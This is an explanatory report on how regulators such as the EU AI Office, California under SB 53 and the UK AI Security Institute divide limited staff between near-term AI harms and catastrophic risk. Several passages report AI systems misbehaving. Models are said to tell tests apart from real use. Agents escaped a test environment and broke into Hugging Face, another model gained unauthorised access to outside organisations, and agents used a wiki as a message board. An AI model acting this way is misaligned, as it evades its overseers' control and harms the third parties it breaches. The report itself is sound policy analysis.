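# How regulators divide limited attention between near-term and catastrophic AI harms

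## The problem of limited staff and many kinds of AI harm

AI regulators are public agencies that oversee how companies and other bodies build and use artificial intelligence. Some, such as data protection authorities, existed long before the current technology and took it on as extra work, while governments created others for AI alone. They watch for very different kinds of harm. Near-term harm is harm from AI that already occurs at scale, such as privacy breaches, disinformation, biased decisions and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video of real people). Catastrophic risk is the chance of a rare event with mass casualties or very large losses. No agency has the staff to pursue all of this, so each one practises triage, deciding which matters to handle first, later or not at all.

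Suppose an office has one investigator free this month. Forty people have complained that a company fed their personal data to an AI system without permission, and investigating the complaints, at half a day each, would fill her month. A developer has also released a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks). Someone ought to check whether it could help an attacker bring down a power grid. That check would also take her all month, and she might find nothing. Either job would keep her from doing the other, an effect known as crowding out.

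An agency has limited staff time, expertise and leadership time to spend on finding, investigating and preventing harm, and a bigger budget adds to these only slowly. Someone who handles privacy complaints well cannot learn in a month to test whether a model writes working attack code, and the people who can do that mostly work for the companies that build the models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Hiring is also slow. US federal agencies needed about a hundred days on average to fill a post in 2023, and Congress caps most federal white-collar salaries at a little under $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Senior staff must then take time to train each recruit. Leadership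 time hardly grows at all, because new inspectors bring their hard cases to the same director. An agency can have outside auditors do some of the checking, but the OECD's *Risk-based regulation* (2021) warns that firms pay for the auditors and try to recover the cost from their customers.

### Four kinds of harm

The AI harms that regulators divide their attention among differ in how often they occur, who notices them, and whether they can be measured or undone.

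Privacy breaches are frequent. People notice some of them, typically when a company writes to admit a leak, and then complain. An agency that acts mainly on such reports practises complaint-led enforcement, and the reports can swamp it. *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, a summary of research by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that most data protection authorities in the EU face large numbers of complaints, too few staff and a growing workload. *GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024) records that the agency's researchers held 70 interviews across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, so the strain predates most of today's AI products. Complaints at least give regulators a rough measure of privacy harm, though their number will also rise if a newspaper explains how to file one. Regulators can repair only part of the harm, because they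 can order a company to delete a database but cannot recall the copies that thieves have sold.

Deepfakes and disinformation are also common, but the data on them are poorer. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, according to the United Nations panel, which also reports that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. The total number is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that systematic data on AI-made scams, blackmail and fake intimate images remained limited. People shown in fake intimate videos often find out eventually, but voters who believe a false claim don't know they have been misled. In the experiments that the UN panel reviewed, false claims were as persuasive as true ones. Platforms can take down a video, but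 an election is much harder to put right. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential vote over digital interference, and the grounds were still in legal dispute in mid-2026.

Bias is the harm that its victims are least able to see. A woman rejected by a hiring tool can't tell from her own rejection whether the tool is biased, since it rejects many men too. If it passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women, only someone with the records of all the applicants can discover the difference, and the employer and the tool's vendor hold those records. A regulator that waits for complaints will hear about little of this bias, so it has to use proactive supervision, which means examining firms without waiting for a complaint or an incident. Once the regulator has the records, bias is probably the easiest of these harms to measure. The employer can also reverse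 a wrong decision if the job is still open.

Catastrophic risk is different on every count, beginning with the fact that nobody has a run of past cases from which to work out a rate. California's legislature gave the idea a legal threshold in 2025 with SB 53, a law that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Catastrophic risk there means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

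- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's frontier AI law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the law does not focus on more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, shares some of California's key definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

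The developer's own testers will probably be the first to notice a danger of this sort, and the regulator will depend on them to report it. Testing is also the main way to measure such dangers, and it is becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The report and the UN panel both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits for proof may get it too late. The OECD chapter notes that financial harm can be corrected after it is discovered, but death cannot.

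### Where the two categories meet

Experts often study near-term harms and catastrophic risks separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight sections on particular risks but none on privacy or bias, because it focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Cyberattacks can fall into both categories. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, and a model better at finding software flaws could help them attack a power grid or a hospital network. Models are quickly improving at this. The United Nations panel reports that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they brought in advanced models. Attackers with the same models could have found those bugs too. An investigator who looks into an AI-assisted ransom attack on one clinic is dealing with a present harm and also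 learning how a far larger attack would work.

SB 53's threshold applies to single incidents, so it can exclude harms that are large in total. If criminals use a model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 firms in 2,000 unconnected attacks, the loss is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. A single $2 billion attack would also fall outside the cyberattack clause if a human directed every step, because that clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight.

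The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a more general reason to doubt the division. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover, which is far worse than fifty deaths. The usual "decisive" view is that an extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster, while her "accumulative" view is that many smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and social trust. Disruptions spread between connected systems and grow through feedback until, past some threshold, a modest shock is enough to cause collapse. In her example scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the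 jobs that existed before 2025.

Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment, without attaching a probability to it or saying where the thresholds lie. If she is right, some ordinary casework on privacy and disinformation also helps prevent catastrophe, and the forty complaints matter more than they seem to. But an agency would need to know which present harms contribute to the build-up. Otherwise, any team could claim that the harms in its own backlog are leading toward collapse.

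### Risk-based regulation

In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Julia Black, then a law professor at the London School of Economics, remarked that each division of an agency is likely to call its own work high risk because the label attracts resources. Black has spent much of her career on risk-based regulation, which directs an agency's effort by assessing how likely and how serious each harm is. Critics object that it treats some firms too lightly and leaves officials too much discretion. Black answers that short-staffed agencies set priorities anyway, sometimes on no good grounds. Managers at one legal services regulator told her that when they looked closely at their inspections, they found that staff spent most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside.

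Black worked out the method's strengths and weaknesses with Robert Baldwin, also of the LSE. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, found five elements that risk-based systems share, whether the agency supervises banks, food or pollution:

1. The agency settles its objectives, the things it wants to protect.
2. It determines its risk appetite: which risks it will tolerate, and at what level.
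3. It assesses how bad each adverse event would be and how likely.
4. It gives firms or activities a score or a rank.
5. It ties supervision, inspection and often enforcement to the scores.

Each of these steps involves more than technical judgment. For example, an office that lists privacy among its objectives but not weapons has decided how its investigators will spend their time before anyone calculates a score.

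A high risk score also doesn't show where an inspector will prevent the most harm. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, has disorganised managers and occupies many sites, and £5,000 of enforcement work would bring its risk down to 70. Millco presents 80 units, has cooperative managers and one site, and the same £5,000 would bring its risk down to 20. A regulator that goes after the highest score prevents 20 units of harm when it could have prevented 60. Budget decisions should therefore depend on averted harm, the harm that an action prevents, rather than on the total harm present. Black and Baldwin would record a firm's readiness to respond separately from its risk score, because raising the scores of stubborn firms would send inspectors to the most expensive cases, and lowering them would reward stubbornness.

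The Millco calculation works because the regulator knows what its £5,000 will achieve. Black and Baldwin acknowledge that regulators often don't know this. When events are rare and unlike one another, past cases give no reliable probabilities, and it is extremely hard to predict how much an intervention will reduce the risk. The investigator faces this problem with the new model. She can say roughly what a month of complaints work will achieve, but she doesn't know the chance that the model contributes to a disaster, or how much a month of her work would lower it. The office also needs some way to convert one harm into another to rank a leaked medical file against a small chance of fifty deaths, and the OECD chapter notes that governments rarely do this with any precision.

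Black and Baldwin therefore ask regulators to treat scores as a starting point and to respond to five other things: the behaviour and culture of firms, the institutions around the agency, the way its tools interact, its own results, and change in any of these. An agency that misses change will "apply yesterday's controls to today's problems", a serious fault when it is reviewing a product released last week. In the interview, Black also raised the question of how much to spend on low risks, which can add up to a fairly high impact over time. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that low risks can add up, but with much higher stakes.

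### Limits on an agency's freedom to choose

The law may already determine how the investigator spends their time. An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law or government gives it, and it often includes a duty to answer the public. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority must handle the complaints it receives and investigate them as far as is appropriate, and a complainant who hears nothing within three months can go to court. An EU office would therefore have a deadline for responding to the forty complaints, but it may have none for the model unless it has duties under another law.

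California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic AI harms by requiring frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review reports from the public, so it can lawfully leave the public's reports unread if it is short of staff. It must also produce an annual summary from January 2027.

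Politicians also steer agencies through budgets and appointments, and by complaining publicly after something goes wrong. Black and Baldwin use "political risk" to mean the danger that a regulator accepts a level of harm that politicians, the media and the public will not. They think this risk often determines how much harm an agency ultimately tolerates, regardless of its scoring system.

US courts mostly leave this choice to the agency. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners sued after the Food and Drug Administration refused their request to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, in part because the agency has to judge whether its resources are better used on this violation or another. The presumption can be overcome where Congress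 has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers, and the Court left open whether it applies to an agency that abandons its statutory responsibilities altogether. A US federal office could therefore set aside the forty complaints to examine the model, or do the reverse, with little risk that a court would intervene. But a court can compel it to perform a specific task that Congress has ordered, such as submitting a report by a fixed date.

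## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, settles part of how regulators divide their attention. It puts the most capable AI models under a single body in Brussels, the AI Office, and leaves most cases of biased AI decisions to authorities in the 27 member states. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it in January 2024, about six months before the Act entered into force.

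### What the office must do

The office's main job is to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that put such models on the EU market. No other authority can enforce the AI Act's rules for these providers, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the dangers, secure it against attackers and report serious incidents.

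Systemic risk in the EU is broader than catastrophic risk in California because it has no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and risks to fundamental rights. Marcelin's examples include harm to democratic processes. A model that could flood an election with false claims might therefore concern the office, but California's law would not cover it.

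The office has been able to compel providers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes an escalating series of powers:

1. The office can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that extends to source code.
3. It can require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

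Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also close a case by making a provider's promises legally binding, which takes much less of a small office's resources than years of litigation.

The office also enforces some of the rules on AI systems, the products that companies build on models. It supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises it. If another firm builds a tutoring app on one of those models, a national authority supervises the app.

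For the products it supervises, the office must check that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, and that AI-made images, audio and video carry the required marks. It also enforces the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The office therefore has direct duties on both deepfakes and rogue models, and its director has to divide attention between them.

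The office also promotes AI. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes an office that represents the Commission in international AI forums, coordinates a network of "AI Factories" and leads the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that shows providers how to meet their duties. The European Commission divides the office into six units, and the one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" has little to do with enforcement. EUbusiness describes another, "AI for Societal Good", that works on weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The office's head is therefore responsible for both encouraging the industry and punishing it, whereas the UK split its financial regulator after the 2008 crisis to give each half a narrower job. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office.

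### Bias and the national authorities

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and a hiring tool counts as high-risk. Its provider will have to check the training data for bias, document how the tool works and make sure a person can overrule it. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, will enforce these duties. They can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. They could obtain the records that the rejected woman in the earlier example never sees.

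National authorities also supervise some systems that the AI Office would otherwise oversee. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the AI Office's authority, including certain high-risk systems and systems for policing, border control, finance and the courts. These exceptions apply even if one company made both the model and the product. They cover many of the decisions where bias does the most damage, such as refusing someone a loan or flagging them to the police.

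Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. Marcelin also reports that researchers worry enforcement will be uneven across countries. Christoph notes that critics already fault some national data protection authorities for inconsistent decisions.

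Dividing the work between Brussels and the member states keeps each side from drawing staff away from the other. The AI Office can assign ten more people to a frontier model without taking anyone off a hiring-bias inspection in Lisbon. One kind of work can still crowd out another within the AI Office, or within a national authority that also checks toys and lifts. But nobody is responsible for comparing the two sides and moving staff to wherever they would prevent more harm.

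### Staff and money

Published staff counts for the office measure different things. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people. This is probably the same safety unit, and the small gap may reflect different dates or different ways of counting contractors and vacant posts. Politis reported a combined 71 people in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

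About half of the AI Office's staff work in the two units that do most of its enforcement, and fewer than a third work in the one that examines the most dangerous models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across both units during 2027, for a total of about 111. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Even if everyone in both units did only that work, the office would be about 50 people short of that recommendation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 staff in the two units.

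In autumn 2025, Transformer put the office's budget at €46.5 million, using figures from the Center for Future Generations. The UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million. Transformer also described obstacles at almost every stage of hiring. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, which is good pay by most standards because EU staff pay little tax, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities, which further limits the pool of candidates. At least two people had already left for the UK institute.

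The AI Office took longest to fill its senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who guides the evaluation of models, closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The safety unit also had no permanent head in autumn 2025, so during the year in which the office was building its methods, it lacked the people best able to decide which model to test first.

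The office makes up for some of this by drawing on outside expertise. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who are exempt from the citizenship rule. The list on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page includes Canadians, Americans and Britons. Most of the experts work in academia, so they can probably give the office only part of their time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

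### How a computing threshold shortens the list

About forty safety staff can't examine every model, and the Act gives them an easy way to shorten the list. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in just under twelve days and California's in almost four months.

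A company knows roughly how much computing it has used without running any safety tests. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Because firms in effect report themselves, the office can reserve its engineers for models above the threshold. Providers of models below it must still supply documentation and a copyright policy, but they don't have to evaluate systemic risks or report serious incidents.

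Under the Act, a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is unusually harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users. The sixty members of the scientific panel help the office find models that the threshold misses. If a simple majority agrees, they can issue an alert, which can prompt the Commission to designate a model. An alert also allows the Commission to demand information or evaluate the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

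Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. More firms cross the threshold of 10^25 operations as chips get cheaper, and better training methods can let a model below the threshold match one that was above it two years earlier. The threshold also does not help with many near-term harms. An app that turns a classmate's photo into a fake nude needs only a tiny fraction of that compute, as does a biased hiring tool. Other parts of the Act cover these, but most of the rules that would apply to the hiring tool are not yet in force.

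### The order in which the rules arrived

The Act takes effect in stages, and legislators changed the later ones in 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generators already on the market; bans on AI-made non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material |
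| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Under the original law, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started in August 2026, together with the powers over general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates Parliament's vote to 16 June 2026 and the Council's adoption to 29 June. The package entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

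The Commission had tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that assess whether a product complies with the law. Standards tell a company in practical terms how to show that, say, its training data are good enough. Virkkunen had opposed a delay as recently as September 2025 and insisted that the standards be ready and the national authorities in place, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Six months later most countries still had no listed contact point. Another stated aim was to reduce the burden on companies, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

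The legislators' decision in effect puts frontier models first and delays most rules on bias. They justified this order by readiness and cost, without ranking one harm above the other. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time because a single office could use them and a Code of Practice was already written. The bias rules needed authorities in 27 member states and a set of technical standards.

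The delay is easier to defend than it first looks if it is judged by how much harm the rules would have prevented. A requirement prevents little bias if nobody can check compliance, and without standards to follow, companies might have spent money on paperwork that inspectors would later reject. The harm to someone rejected by a biased system is also partly reversible, unlike the harm from a mass-casualty attack.

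But the delay lasts sixteen months, and the harm continues throughout. Suppose the hiring tool from the earlier example, which passed 20 fewer women than men in every 100, screens 10,000 qualified women a month. Each month it would reject 2,000 women who would have passed if they were men, or 32,000 by December 2027, by which time most of those jobs will have been filled. EU discrimination and data protection law still apply, but they rely heavily on complaints, and bias leads to few. The delay also reduces pressure on the governments and standards bodies that were late, and it puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage. Virkkunen herself had warned that delays could undermine legal certainty.

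Other critics suspect an economic motive. According to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that tight budgets and staffing had hampered enforcement. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The newspaper's charge is hard to separate from the readiness argument, because a government worried about competitiveness has little reason to hurry its standards along.

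The same amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, with immediate effect, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. To find out whether its tool treats applicants differently by sex or ethnicity, a company has to know those traits, and data protection law restricts the use of some of that information. Firms that want to test for bias can now do so more easily, but those most likely to have a problem have no new reason to test until the high-risk rules begin.

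The delay freed almost no staff at the AI Office because the postponed work belonged mainly to national authorities. The amendments also added to the office's work by giving it authority over products such as ChatGPT. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Commission had planned 53 extra staff for this work and for a testing scheme. Christoph warned in May 2026 that the new tasks would further strain an already understaffed office.

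### The first information requests

For a year before it had formal powers, the office relied on informal exchanges with providers about how they meet the rules, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". It still prefers to start with these dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They are quick and need few staff, but they depend on the company's goodwill.

Christoph had argued that the office's first steps would show whether it supervised proactively, by sending routine requests to many firms, or reactively, by waiting for something to go wrong. The office chose routine requests, sending letters titled "Simple request for information" on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed the letters to Euractiv that week, in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE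 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data, or had not answered informal questions, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. As Virkkunen described them, the requests did not cover deepfakes or biased decisions. Copyright is neither a catastrophic risk nor among the near-term harms that worry the public most, but it took up a good part of the office's first formal action, probably because the duty was already in force and a missing summary is easy to spot.

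The office also chose which firms to send requests to partly by how cooperative they had been. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Christoph reports that the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and send more requests to those that don't, of which Meta is the best known. This saves staff time and gives firms a reason to sign, but a cooperative firm can still have weak controls. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, and in the summer of 2026 they each lost control of models they were testing.

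The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other firms' models. Whistleblowers could alert it to dangers outsiders would not notice. The public channel could fill up as the data protection authorities' inboxes did, and the same two units would presumably have to read what comes in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

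In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Hugging Face case became public days before the AI Office gained the power to compel anyone to answer questions.

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. On the 11th its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. By then OpenAI had filed an incident report about a separate case, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say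 when the report arrived. The timing matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal information requests because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which draws on Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on how well people can monitor models. After the summer's incidents, Voss said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-moving developments, and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

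Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed the requests to both companies and said officials were still assessing the replies. The Commission had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

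A formal case would also test the law, because the Act exempts research and generally also testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If those lawyers are right, two investigations could occupy a large part of a forty-person unit for months and end without a penalty. The Commission's early cases against online platforms under its Digital Services Act, a law on illegal and harmful content, also brought no fines in their first year, although Christoph thinks they made platforms take the rules more seriously. If the Commission's reading holds, the same staff time would extend its oversight to internal testing by every frontier developer that sells in the EU.

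## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and older regulators

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute studies the most capable models but, unlike the EU's AI Office, has no authority over the companies that make them. Regulators that predate the current technology apply general laws to privacy breaches, deepfakes and biased decisions. In May 2026, a minister defended this arrangement in the House of Commons by pointing to existing rules that cover AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

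### From safety to security

The institute began with a meeting in Downing Street in 2023, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace surprised even them. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its remit at launch ranged from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI altogether.

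A House of Lords committee complained a few months later that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. The committee wanted more work on near-term security and societal risks, as SCL, an organisation for technology lawyers, reported. The next government narrowed the remit further. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He wrote that the team did not concentrate on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", in a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

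Kyle said other parts of his department were handling those questions. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to address bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system works safely and as claimed. He didn't mention the regulators that enforce discrimination and privacy law.

Kyle argued that the new name better described what the team had always done, which is only partly true given its remit at launch. He also kept some near-term harms on the institute's agenda. Alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, he listed fraud and child sexual abuse, and he created a criminal misuse team to work on such crimes with the Home Office. Almost everyone agrees that the near-term harms he kept are crimes, while the ones he dropped require someone to judge what is fair or what people may say. The institute depends on American companies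 to let it test their models, so it probably had good reason to stay out of disputes about fairness and speech.

### Testing without powers

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and its technical staff at more than 100, in addition to policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has more than £15 million to give out in research grants and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release and works in seven main areas:

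- cyber misuse, or how much AI can help with cyberattacks
- safeguards, the features meant to stop misuse
- alignment, or how reliably a system behaves as its makers intend
- control, or how people can oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, including whether a system can copy itself or do AI research on its own
- human influence, or how AI could change people's views
- societal resilience as critical sectors adopt AI

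The institute's work on human influence relates to disinformation, so the institute did not drop that topic entirely when it was renamed. None of the seven areas is about bias.

The institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, but it can't demand a document or fine anyone. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator" and relies on voluntary cooperation. They found ten gaps in the UK's framework. No law gives the state access to models, requires companies to report incidents, or lets anyone halt a release. The MPs also noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction, so new powers might be hard to use.

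The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report is right, the institute's hundred specialists could not make Anthropic share it. Companies benefit from cooperating because they get expert testing at public expense, but they can stop whenever they choose.

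Ministers have wavered over whether to change this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier plan for a bill that would have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers of CMS, who thinks Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but the law doesn't ban developing these models.

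In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament's laws on child labour in mills had achieved little and the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them across thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute has many more experts, but the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent and penalise him for what they found.

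### The regulators for present harms

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and had around a thousand staff in 2025. Its powers cover any AI system that uses personal data, so it can address some bias as well as privacy problems. In 2024 it audited companies that make AI hiring tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. These proactive audits uncovered faults that rejected applicants could hardly have known to complain about.

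Ofcom, the communications regulator, had roughly 1,500 staff in 2025 to cover broadcasting, phones, post, radio spectrum and online content. Its main AI work comes through the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal material, whether a person or a machine made it. Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms on 9 September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

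The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law in workplaces, schools, housing and public services. It has around 200 staff, and its core budget stayed at about £17 million a year for most of the decade to 2025. It has no duty to investigate every complaint, and it can't afford to take on many cases. It helped to fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats who lost his work after the company's facial recognition checks failed to match his selfies to his photo. Uber Eats settled in 2024 and paid him, but the settlement set no precedent for other couriers.

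These regulators overlap in places and leave gaps in others. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The prisoner profiling could concern the ICO, the EHRC and the prisons inspectorate, and each could reasonably assume another was looking into it.

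### What the privacy regulator owes each complainant

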